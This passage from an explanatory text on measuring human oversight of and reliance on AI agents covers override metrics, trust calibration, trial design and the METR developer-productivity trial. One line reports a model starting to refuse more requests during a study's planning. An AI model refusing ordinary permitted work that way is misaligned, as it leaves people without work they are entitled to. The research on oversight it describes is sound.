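A trajectory has no single obvious unit for counting overrides. Suppose an analyst supervises ten forecasting runs of 40 steps each. In each run, three steps need the analyst's approval because they delete or recode data. The analyst overrides the agent six times, across four of the runs, and five of those overrides are refusals to approve a step.

| Unit | Calculation | Override rate |
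|---|---|---|
| Step | 6 of 400 | 1.5% |
| Run | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Consequential action | 5 of 30 | 17% |

The override rate per step falls if the agent splits the same work into smaller steps, and the rate per run counts a small correction the same as a complete takeover. When the concern is lasting damage, the rate per consequential action is a better measure because the analyst has a clear chance to accept or refuse each one. However, counting refusals misses errors that never trigger a request for approval.

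The two-by-two table also needs adapting. If the agent deletes the early rows at step 6, every later step uses incomplete data, even if its code is correct. Marking all those steps wrong would count one mistake dozens of times. Evaluators could instead mark the step where each error first appears and check whether the analyst caught it before the end. They also need to record what was on the screen, because an analyst who never saw step 6 did not meaningfully accept it.

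Late corrections require more rework. The analyst can restore the rows at step 7 by changing one line, but at step 38 the agent must rebuild the features and refit the models. The number of steps or minutes between an error and its correction is therefore a useful measure. Analysts can also step in too early, when the agent would have detected the problem itself two steps later.

To find out whether an intervention helped, researchers can save the state of the run just before it and let the agent continue from there without the user's message. An agent's behavior varies between runs, so this has to be repeated. If 8 of 20 continuations succeed without the message and 15 of 20 succeed with it, the intervention raised the chance of success by an estimated 35 percentage points. This method doesn't work when the user takes over the task or the agent has changed something in the outside world.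 In those cases, experts can audit the overrides, as they did in a trial in Kenyan clinics.

### Delegating unseen and adopting seen answers

An analyst can decide to rely on an agent before seeing its work, by leaving it to update the stock system, or afterwards, by reading a finished forecast and deciding whether to use it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of decision with the same people. They recruited 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and played 24 games with 16 AI agents that other participants had built. Before each round, every team picked two agents as teammates.

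In one phase of the game, a moderator read a question aloud and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption could lose the team five points and bar the whole team from answering the question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, but had to decide without knowing what it would answer next. In the other phase, the team gave its own answer, saw both agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Muted agents still made suggestions in this phase, so a team could use an agent's knowledge without trusting it to decide when to interrupt.

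Eight of the nine teams benefited from muting agents. Gor and colleagues found that the teams gained 79% of the points that an ideal policy with advance knowledge of every question and answer would have gained. Teams muted at the ideal moment in 9% of cases, too late in 73% and too early in 18%. The early decisions came almost ten questions too soon on average, in games of twenty. Some lateness was unavoidable, because a team has no reason to mute an agent until it has seen that agent fail.

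When teams could see the answers, they did well:

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two agents on each question | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams' final answers were correct more often than they would have been with a perfect choice between the two agents' answers. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct answer, and that agents misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their initial answer was correct. The 1.7% figure overstates how well teams resisted wrong advice, because in many of those cases the agents were also right. When neither agent supported a team's correct answer, the team abandoned it in 12.9% of 62 cases, which is closer to what relative self-reliance measures.

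Agreement between an agent and the team could also do harm. When one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). When people and agents disagreed, using the agents' confidence scores to choose the right answer worked barely better than chance.

The players were motivated experts working in their own field, which is rare in this research. But a quiz answer takes seconds to read, and the players could often recognise a right answer once they saw it, whereas an analyst can't recognise a sound forecast so easily. The agents also used models from 2024 and 2025. The study didn't randomise confidence scores or explanations, so it can't show which of them changed the teams' decisions.

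### Trust that matches reliability

In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it.

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely that trust varies with the system's capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An analyst whose trust is highly specific might trust the agent to clean dates but not to choose a test period, and might trust it less in the weeks after a new store opens.

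Calibrated trust in the full sense varies with the agent's reliability case by case, so it needs resolution and specificity as well as calibration on average. Suppose the agent is right on 160 of 200 forecasts. One analyst gives every forecast an 80% chance of being right. Another gives 160 of the forecasts a 90% chance, and 144 of those are right. The second analyst gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 of those are right. Both analysts' percentages match the results perfectly, but only the second analyst knows which forecasts to check. The second analyst also has the better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and the first analyst scores 0.16 and the second 0.12.

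People who trust a system too much may stop checking it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that its automated navigation had malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

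Automation bias is only one possible cause of over-reliance. An analyst might accept a bad forecast because nothing on the screen revealed the fault, because the analyst lacked the knowledge to see it, or because checking would have been more trouble than the occasional error. To attribute the mistake to automation bias, researchers need to show that the evidence was available and that the person would probably have used it without the agent's advice. They can show the second by recording the person's answer before the advice appears, or by comparing the results with those of a control group that gets no advice.

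### Questionnaires, stated confidence and behaviour

Researchers measure trust in three main ways:

| Measure | Example | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rating "I can rely on the system" from 1 to 5 | General attitudes to technology, which system the person has in mind |
| Stated confidence | "This forecast has a 70% chance of being right" | Skill at judging probabilities |
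| Behaviour | Accepting, checking or overriding a forecast | Deadlines, effort, self-confidence, company rules |

One of the best-known trust questionnaires, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has 12 statements about trust and distrust, each rated from 1 to 7. Later questionnaires have only a few statements, so researchers can repeat them during a task without tiring people. Both kinds can show whether trust rose or fell. But a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular agent accuracy, so a questionnaire alone can't show whether trust is calibrated. Researchers can check calibration by asking people to state their confidence as a probability and comparing it with results over many cases. However, an analyst who has missed an error may still report high confidence.

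Questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-reported reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

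People's behaviour can differ from their trust for ordinary reasons. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system but don't have time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who doesn't trust a bank adviser but still thinks following the advice is the best option. Similarly, an analyst who trusts the agent may check every forecast because the company requires it. An analyst who distrusts it may accept a forecast ten minutes before a deadline, and a low override rate in that case would reflect the deadline more than trust.

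Questionnaire wording also matters when several parties share the work. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser, in some conditions with an AI that caught the adviser's mistakes. The mistakes lowered trust in the adviser, but seeing the AI correct them did not raise trust in the AI. A manager who receives a forecast from an analyst and an agent could also rate the two differently, so an item about "the system" would be ambiguous. Other scales, such as those in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), measure how cooperative an AI seems and whether working with it feels like being on a team. These qualities are related to trust but distinct from it, since people might well enjoy working with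 an unreliable agent.

### How beliefs change with experience

Trust can't stay calibrated unless people learn from the agent's successes and failures. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this learning in 240 people recruited online. Each person did ten trials of three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. In every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. They also stated how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time and rated their trust on two short items.

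Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in belief with Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far new evidence should move a probability. In their model:

Ideal change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is the weight of the person's starting belief, expressed as a number of earlier answers. The researchers estimated n₀ by asking what people would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% with an n₀ of 9 should drop to 63% after one wrong answer. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which would leave this person at about 66%.

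Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality. Outside the experiment, some carry-over may be sensible, because a system that does well at one task is often good at others. But an analyst who has seen an agent write excellent code may wrongly expect its judgement about missing data to be equally good.

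These beliefs affected whether people let the AI answer. In a model that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, and self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. People who were generally more willing to trust automation also started with a higher belief in the AI, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point scale of that willingness.

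A trust rating from a single short session may therefore reflect people's earlier experience with AI as much as the agent under test. Repeated measurements would show whether, and how quickly, trust moves towards the agent's real reliability. The participants in this experiment had unusually good conditions for learning because they saw the correct answer moments after each decision. A retail analyst may wait a month to find out whether a forecast was right, and by then the company may have replaced the agent with a new version.

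## Designing a study with and without the agent

A company that wants to know whether its analysts should use a forecasting agent must make many design choices before the first analyst starts work, and statistical analysis can rarely repair a bad one. Two works from 2026 cover most of these choices. Paskov and colleagues identified nine recurring challenges in interviews with 16 researchers who run uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* draws 33 guidelines from established practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

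### Question, population and tasks

A testable question specifies the people, the work, the version of the agent, the alternative and the outcome. The company might ask whether its forecasters reach a correct forecast at least 20% faster with this agent than with their usual tools alone. A trial this month can measure only how well people use AI now, not how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse the two.

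The company must also decide whether the agent has to make forecasts more accurate or only keep them about as accurate. If the agent saves a lot of time, slightly less accurate forecasts may be acceptable. Researchers then run a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss of accuracy is smaller than a margin they chose in advance. Finding "no significant difference" doesn't establish that the loss is this small, because a small study can easily miss a large loss.

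Experts are expensive, so researchers often study similar people instead. One practitioner studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Such a substitution can change the result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without an AI tool. Where the AI had wrongly flagged a healthy artery, trainees were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. The most experienced radiologists were certain in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each group had only three people, so these numbers are rough, but a study of trainees alone would have made the tool look far more misleading than it was for specialists. The guidelines advise researchers to define the population by AI skill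 as well as professional expertise, and to measure both before assigning anyone to a group.

Tasks should also be a fair sample. The company could draw 40 past forecasting requests at random from its files, which is safer than picking ones that suit the agent. It should fix the list before anyone knows which tasks will go to the agent, or analysts may save the messy ones for it. A pilot can then show whether the tasks are so easy that everyone succeeds or so hard that nobody does. Even a good sample represents only the work it was drawn from. Practitioners who study misuse warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others. Similarly, a trial on established products provides little evidence about new ones.

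### The control condition

The measured effect of an agent depends on what the comparison group may use. The practitioners described controls that ranged from basic web search to help from human experts. For the retail company, the main options are:

| What the comparison group may use | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheets and statistical software, no AI | The total effect of AI |
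| Usual tools, including a chatbot | What the agent adds to current practice |
| The previous version of the agent | The effect of the upgrade |
| A second analyst who checks the work | Whether the agent can stand in for a colleague |

The last option has a precedent in radiology. The US Food and Drug Administration has published guidance on clinician studies of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans. The guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), lists having two clinicians read each scan as a possible control when the software gives a second opinion.

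Banning AI in the comparison group gives the sharpest contrast, but working without AI is becoming less common, and some professionals now refuse to join a study that might require it. When a company is deciding whether to buy the agent, its usual tools are the better comparison. Those tools keep improving, so the study report should list exactly what participants had.

Apart from the agent, the two conditions should be identical. If the agent comes with a better data viewer, the viewer may account for part of the gain. The trial guidelines recommend giving the comparison group the same interface with the AI features switched off. That works for an agent built into a spreadsheet, but it makes less sense if the comparison group is meant to represent ordinary work in a different program.

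### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise people, tasks, the order of conditions or whole teams:

| Design | How it works | Main gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Each expert works in one condition throughout | Can follow learning over weeks | Differences between experts hide the effect unless the study is large |
| Tasks within a person | A random draw decides, for each task, whether the expert may use the agent | Compares experts with themselves | Lessons from the agent carry over to tasks without it |
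| Crossover with a washout period | Each expert does the same tasks twice, weeks apart, once in each condition | Compares the same person on the same task | Experts remember the tasks, or the agent changes in between |
| Clusters | Whole teams or offices get the agent or do without | Limits sharing between the groups | Few independent units |

Carry-over usually makes the agent look less useful. An analyst who sees the agent handle missing rows well may copy the method in the next task, where the agent isn't available. Randomly assigning each person to work either with or without the agent avoids this but requires many more participants.

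In a crossover, the gap between sessions gives people time to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, six readers judged half the cases with AI and half without, waited a month, and then swapped. If everyone had worked without AI first, researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the AI from any change in the readers' speed or tiredness between sessions. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists always read each chest X-ray unaided and then looked again with the software, so any improvement could have come partly from the second look.

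Four weeks may be enough to forget one scan among many, but an analyst will probably remember a forecast that took half an hour to build. For long tasks, researchers can instead prepare two sets of tasks of similar difficulty. Half the analysts do set A with the agent and set B without it, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody repeats a task, and differences in difficulty between the sets cancel out on average.

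Randomising teams makes sense when colleagues share code and advice, but the more alike teammates are, the more participants the study needs. If each team has m people and a share ρ of the variation in results lies between teams, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many participants as it would if teammates' results were unrelated. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many. If the study randomises individuals and ignores the teams, the analysis will overstate its precision, because teammates' results will still be related.

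One practitioner pointed out that many firms release new tools in phases because they can't give them to everyone at once. If office capacity or geography decides who goes first, researchers can compare early and late users at little extra cost. The comparison is much weaker if keen teams volunteer to go first.

### Many experts judging the same cases

Radiology's standard design for testing experts with and without a computer aid is the multi-reader multi-case study. Several clinicians (readers) judge a shared set of scans (cases) under both conditions. In the fully crossed version, every reader judges every case both ways, which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

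Suppose five readers each judge 200 scans with and without an AI aid. They produce 2,000 judgements, but the study still contains only five people. If two of them benefit unusually from the aid, adding scans will make the estimate of their benefit more precise, but it won't make them more typical. Adding readers likewise won't make an unusual set of scans more typical. Statisticians treat readers and cases as random when both are samples from wider groups, and as fixed when the conclusions cover only the ones in the study.

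A simplified formula shows why both numbers matter:

Variance of the estimated benefit = V(readers) / R + V(cases) / C + V(rest) / (R × C)

R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. V(readers) is how much the benefit varies from reader to reader, V(cases) is how much it varies from case to case, and V(rest) is the remaining variation, such as when a reader benefits only on one kind of scan. Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) gives a longer version that separates diseased from healthy cases.

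Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, worked through an example with data from five radiologists who had compared two kinds of scan for tears in the aorta. They measured accuracy by the chance that a reader rates a diseased case as more suspicious than a healthy one. To detect a difference of 0.05 in that chance with 80% power, meaning an 80% probability of finding a real difference of that size, a study would need:

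| Readers | Cases |
|---|---|
| 3 | No solution up to 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

With five readers, 126 cases would seem to be enough if the analysis treated the readers as fixed, and 166 if it treated the cases as fixed, but the results would then apply only to those readers or those cases. The crossed design also needs fewer readers, since eight can do the work of 20 who each use only one kind of scan.

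Researchers still run analyses that ignore variation between participants or between the items they respond to, although *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the substantial biases this causes. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 208 readings and collected 360, but these came from nine radiologists and 20 scans. Their significance tests therefore probably overstate how confident we can be that the results apply to other radiologists and scans. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treats both readers and cases as random factors.

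A fully crossed study takes a lot of expert time. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* describes a design that takes less, in which 16 readers split 480 prostate scans. Each reader read 30 scans, half with AI and half without, then read them again four weeks later with the conditions swapped. That came to 60 readings per person, compared with 960 if everyone had read every scan both ways. However, this design needs many more cases with known answers.

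The design transfers well to experiments in which experts check finished agent runs, because everyone can see the same saved trajectory. It fits live work less well, because two analysts who start from the same request will get different runs, and their instructions will make the runs differ even more. Researchers can still give everyone the same tasks, but the agent's own variation then adds to V(rest).

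### Planting known errors

Because a good agent makes few mistakes, researchers who want to measure over-reliance often have to plant some. They can edit the agent's output or replay real runs in which it failed.

Researchers might run the forecasting agent on 100 old requests, check every result, and pick a few faulty runs and more sound ones. They would then show each analyst a mixture without revealing how many were faulty. Without the sound runs, an analyst who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, used two error-free tasks and three with artificial errors.

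Editing an agent's answers gives researchers the most control. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers. Their 77 participants solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip, and the researchers scored how much the false information influenced the final answers. However, the researchers told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made the tasks hard to finish without it, so people who were free to ignore it might have relied on it less.

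Editing an agent's run is harder than editing a single answer. If researchers insert, at step 6, the line that deletes the early rows, all the later tables and scores must reflect the missing rows. They should let the agent continue from the altered step, or the inconsistency will reveal the error. Natural errors avoid this problem. For agents that test software, *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) proposes using programs with known, naturally occurring faults. However, researchers can't choose where natural errors occur, and they need an answer key they can defend. Kim and colleagues relied on the agreement of two senior specialists because the definitive test for aneurysms was available for only one of their 20 patients.

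Planted errors can also lower trust. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten diagrams from an AI tool, with one, three or five errors among them. Participants then bid to use the tool on new tasks that paid 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

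Results from a study with many errors may not carry over to a workplace with few. Suppose half the runs in a study are faulty, and analysts produce a correct forecast in 98% of the sound runs and 40% of the faulty ones. Their overall accuracy is 69%. If only 5% of runs are faulty in practice, reweighting the results gives an overall accuracy of about 95%. But that figure holds only if analysts check just as carefully when errors are rare. They probably don't, so their accuracy on faulty runs may be below 40%.

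Researchers can try to restore trust before the test. Kim and colleagues showed their radiologists five cases that the AI had got right, and didn't tell them that half the test cases contained a false alarm. This reduces suspicion but may create some of the over-reliance that the study measures. Their case selection suits research on automation bias, but not estimates of how much the tool helps in practice. For such estimates, the FDA accepts extra diseased or difficult cases but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them.

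A more realistic plan is to plant one error per analyst among many sound runs, though this makes the estimate of over-reliance less precise. If 8 of 20 analysts accept the error, the over-reliance rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 64%. In either plan, analysts should work on a copy of the company's systems so that no planted error ends up in a real stock order, and researchers should tell them about the errors afterwards.

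### Training and running the study

Training affects the result as much as the choice of agent does. One practitioner said that a novice might get little from AI today but succeed on the same question after six months of learning. Researchers can measure participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance the groups on it and give everyone a short introduction. If only the agent group gets training in forecasting, researchers can't separate the effect of the agent from that of the training. A trial about the first week of use needs little practice beforehand, while one about normal use may need several weeks.

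An agent can also change during a study without notice. One practitioner saw the same model start refusing more requests while the team was still planning its experiment. If an update reaches all users at once, the trial still gives a valid average over the versions but doesn't describe any single version. If the update reaches some users earlier, people in the same group receive different treatments. The best remedy is to fix the agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions for the whole study. If the provider won't guarantee this, researchers can log every version number and rerun a few standard tasks each week to detect changes.

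People in the comparison group may use AI anyway, which researchers call contamination. This is a bigger risk than in a drug trial because chatbots are much easier to get than experimental drugs. Suppose the comparison group uses AI on 30% of its tasks and benefits as much from it as the agent group does. A true time saving of 20% would then look like about 15%, and the study would need roughly twice as many tasks to detect it. Practitioners have suggested restricting laptops, blocking websites, scheduling the two groups separately, and letting participants admit to using AI without losing their pay.

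Excluding the data of people who broke the rules can bias the result, because struggling analysts may be the most tempted to cheat, and removing them makes the comparison group look better than it was. The trial guidelines recommend a main analysis that keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, whatever they did. A second analysis can estimate the effect of actual use. In the example above, it would divide the difference in average log time by 0.7, the gap between 100% use in one group and 30% in the other.

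Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have an agent. People who expect it to help may try harder with it. Those without it may lose motivation, which inflates the agent's apparent benefit, or work harder to show they can do without it, which shrinks that benefit. Researchers can keep graders and analysts unaware of who had the agent, describe the study neutrally and promise the comparison group access afterwards, but participants will still have expectations. If a company wants to know what will happen when it introduces the agent, those expectations are part of the effect it should measure. If it wants to compare two agents' abilities, they can distort the results.

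Paskov and colleagues match their nine challenges to possible remedies. The table gives the main ones:

| Challenge | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only part of the real work | One attack route stands in for many | Shared task libraries, scores for each subtask |
| Unclear control condition | Programmers had autocomplete before AI assistants | State which tools the AI replaces |
| Suitable participants are scarce | Law students replace lawyers | Study phased releases to real users |
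| Uneven and changing AI skill | Novices can't yet use the tool well | Measure skill, balance groups, train |
| Changing models | The same model refuses more requests | Fixed versions and version records |
| Contamination and sharing | The control group opens a chatbot | Blocked sites, separate schedules, amnesty |
| No blinding of participants | Users expect AI to help | Blind the graders and analysts |
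| Secrecy | Readers can't tell if participants had a day or a week | Fuller reports for approved readers |
| Results that date quickly | A new model needs new participants | Record versions and fix reference points |

Paskov and colleagues consider only one of the nine, changing models, to be specific to language models. Researchers in medicine and economics have experience with the others, though their usual remedies don't always suffice. The remedies in the paper were proposed by practitioners in interviews in July and August 2025, and nobody has compared them experimentally. The sample was also narrow, since 14 of the 16 practitioners worked at institutions in the United States and only one worked at an AI company.

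### Grading and the analysis plan

Because participants know their condition, a study's fairness depends largely on blind grading. Researchers should also define in advance what counts as catching an error. If the agent wrongly deletes rows, an analyst might restore them, point out the deletion without fixing it, or ask a vague question about missing data that happens to make the agent look again. These responses deserve different scores, and choosing the scoring rule after seeing the results would let researchers pick the over-reliance rate they prefer.

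Researchers should post the analysis plan in a public registry before they start collecting data. The plan should specify the main outcome, the statistical model, the rules for excluding participants and how to handle people who ignored their assigned condition. For repeated tasks, the model should include random effects for both experts and tasks. The guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups, such as junior and senior analysts, takes about four times the sample needed for the overall effect. Most expert studies can therefore only explore such differences.

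### How many tasks and experts

Suppose the company wants to detect a 20% cut in time. On the log scale, a 20% cut is a difference of 0.223, because ln(0.8) = −0.223. Suppose also that log times have a residual standard deviation of 0.8, which is the variation left after the analysis accounts for differences between experts and the expected length of each task. The number of tasks per condition is:

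n = 2 × σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

σ is 0.8 and δ is 0.223. For a two-sided test at the 5% level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84:

n = 2 × 0.64 × 7.85 / 0.0498 ≈ 202

If each analyst did 20 tasks, ten with the agent and ten without, 21 analysts would be enough. If the company instead randomly assigned each analyst to work either with or without the agent, differences in their general speed would add noise to the comparison. With a standard deviation of 0.5 between analysts in log time, the company would need 178 analysts doing 20 tasks each, although measuring everyone's speed beforehand would lower that number.

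The figure of 21 assumes that the agent helps every analyst equally. If the effect varies between analysts with a standard deviation of τ on the log scale, the number needed, with ten tasks per condition each, is (τ² + 0.128) × 7.85 / 0.0498. The last column below replaces 7.85 with 13.31, the value for a significance threshold of 0.005:

| Variation in the effect (τ) | Analysts needed at 0.05 | Analysts needed at 0.005 |
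|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 59 |

A τ of 0.3 is plausible, and it means that about two thirds of analysts fall between a 41% time saving and an 8% slowdown. With that much variation, a study with fewer than 15 analysts could not reach 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, however many tasks each one did. The formula is approximate, and very small studies need a few more people than it gives.

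### A stricter threshold when experts are scarce

The trial guidelines set a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI, instead of the usual 0.05. This lowers the chance that a study will find an effect when the agent has none from 5% to 0.5%. The reasons given are that early studies set precedents, researchers have many ways to analyse the same data, and companies and governments may act on a false result. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

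The stricter threshold requires about 70% more data for the same power. That may be feasible with online volunteers, but a hospital or a small firm may have no more experts to recruit. If the retail company has only 21 analysts, moving to 0.005 cuts the power of its study from about 80% to 50%, even if the agent helps all of them equally. The exception for very large studies would rarely apply. Among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, the median had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000 in total.

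For planning, the guidelines suggest assuming an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A study with 55 people in each group and one result per person would have about a 55% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and about a 24% chance at 0.005. At the stricter threshold, most real effects of that size would go undetected, and those detected would tend to look larger than they are. The missed effects can include harms. If 20 surgeons make more mistakes with an agent and p is 0.03, a hospital shouldn't ignore the result just because it misses the 0.005 threshold.

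The threshold makes more sense as a condition for strong claims, such as an announcement that an agent makes experts faster in general, than as a condition for publishing a study or acting on it. The guidelines recommend reporting exact p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals, and describing evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of sorting it into significant and non-significant. They also note that small teams may struggle with the cost, and that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. When experts are scarce, comparing each person with and without the agent will usually help more than a stricter threshold. Several small studies with the same tasks and outcome measures can then together provide the stronger evidence.

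## Trials with software developers and data analysts

Early experiments suggested that AI makes programmers much faster. In the best known, 95 developers built a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, finished about 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, notes that people widely repeated this figure, which came from one two-hour exercise. Later field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm covered 4,867 developers. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports a combined 26% increase in completed tasks, with the largest gains among less experienced developers.

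Neither result settles how AI affects experts' work. Writing a small web server is unlike most professional programming, and the models' training data probably included many similar servers. The number of completed tasks can rise without any extra work if developers split the same job into smaller pieces.

### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR designed to avoid both problems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

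The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Because they listed the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting a task afterwards. The trial covered 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. It paid the developers $150 an hour.

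When they could use AI, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also use another tool or no AI. Another developer usually reviewed the code, and the recorded time included making any changes the reviewer requested, so a quick but poor solution would not have counted as fast. Developers reported their own times, and the researchers compared many of them with screen recordings.

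Some tasks are much longer than others, so the analysis used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty. In simplified form:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI tools and 0 otherwise, and the percentage change in time is e^b − 1. The estimate of b was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to have slightly longer forecasts, and the formula corrects for this.

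The interval comes close to zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, so the result would miss the trial guidelines' threshold of 0.005 for novel claims. It is reasonable evidence that AI did not make these 16 people much faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

### Feeling faster

The developers expected AI to save time, and after the trial they still believed it had. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result.

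| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times in both conditions. But they misjudged how AI affected those times.

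One participant, Domenic Denicola, who maintains a web-browser simulator called jsdom, gives a plausible explanation on domenic.me. Denicola made a game of getting the agent to write dozens of similar tests with as little help as possible, and found this more fun than typing them out. But the agent kept breaking the project's conventions, got stuck on trivial errors and needed constant checking. Without AI, Denicola just wrote code that was already familiar.

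Individual experience is also a poor guide because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. One of Denicola's tasks with AI took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes, but it might have taken even longer without AI. Another task, done without AI, took 90 minutes instead of 60. A developer who sees only one outcome per task has little chance to correct a mistaken belief about the tool.

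### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They found evidence for five:

| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too much optimism about AI | Developers expected a 24% saving |
| Deep knowledge of the code | The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew better |
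| Large, complex projects | Developers reported that AI did worse in them |
| Unreliable AI | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output |
| Unwritten project knowledge | Developers reported that AI did not use it |

The developers' optimism matters because they were free not to use the AI. Unreliable suggestions waste little time if a person knows when to ignore the tool. The slowdown therefore suggests that the developers often used AI when it didn't help, or that they accepted slower work because it was easier. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues list this tradeoff among ten explanations with mixed or unclear evidence.

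Those ten also include overusing AI because of the experiment, waiting for the AI to respond, and lacking skill with the tools. Developers who admitted to overusing AI had a similar slowdown to the others, as did those who had used Cursor before. Developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting. The evidence went against the remaining six explanations, including cheating, outdated models and the choice of statistical method. Researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. The trial was too small to test the explanations separately, so even the five likely ones are tentative.

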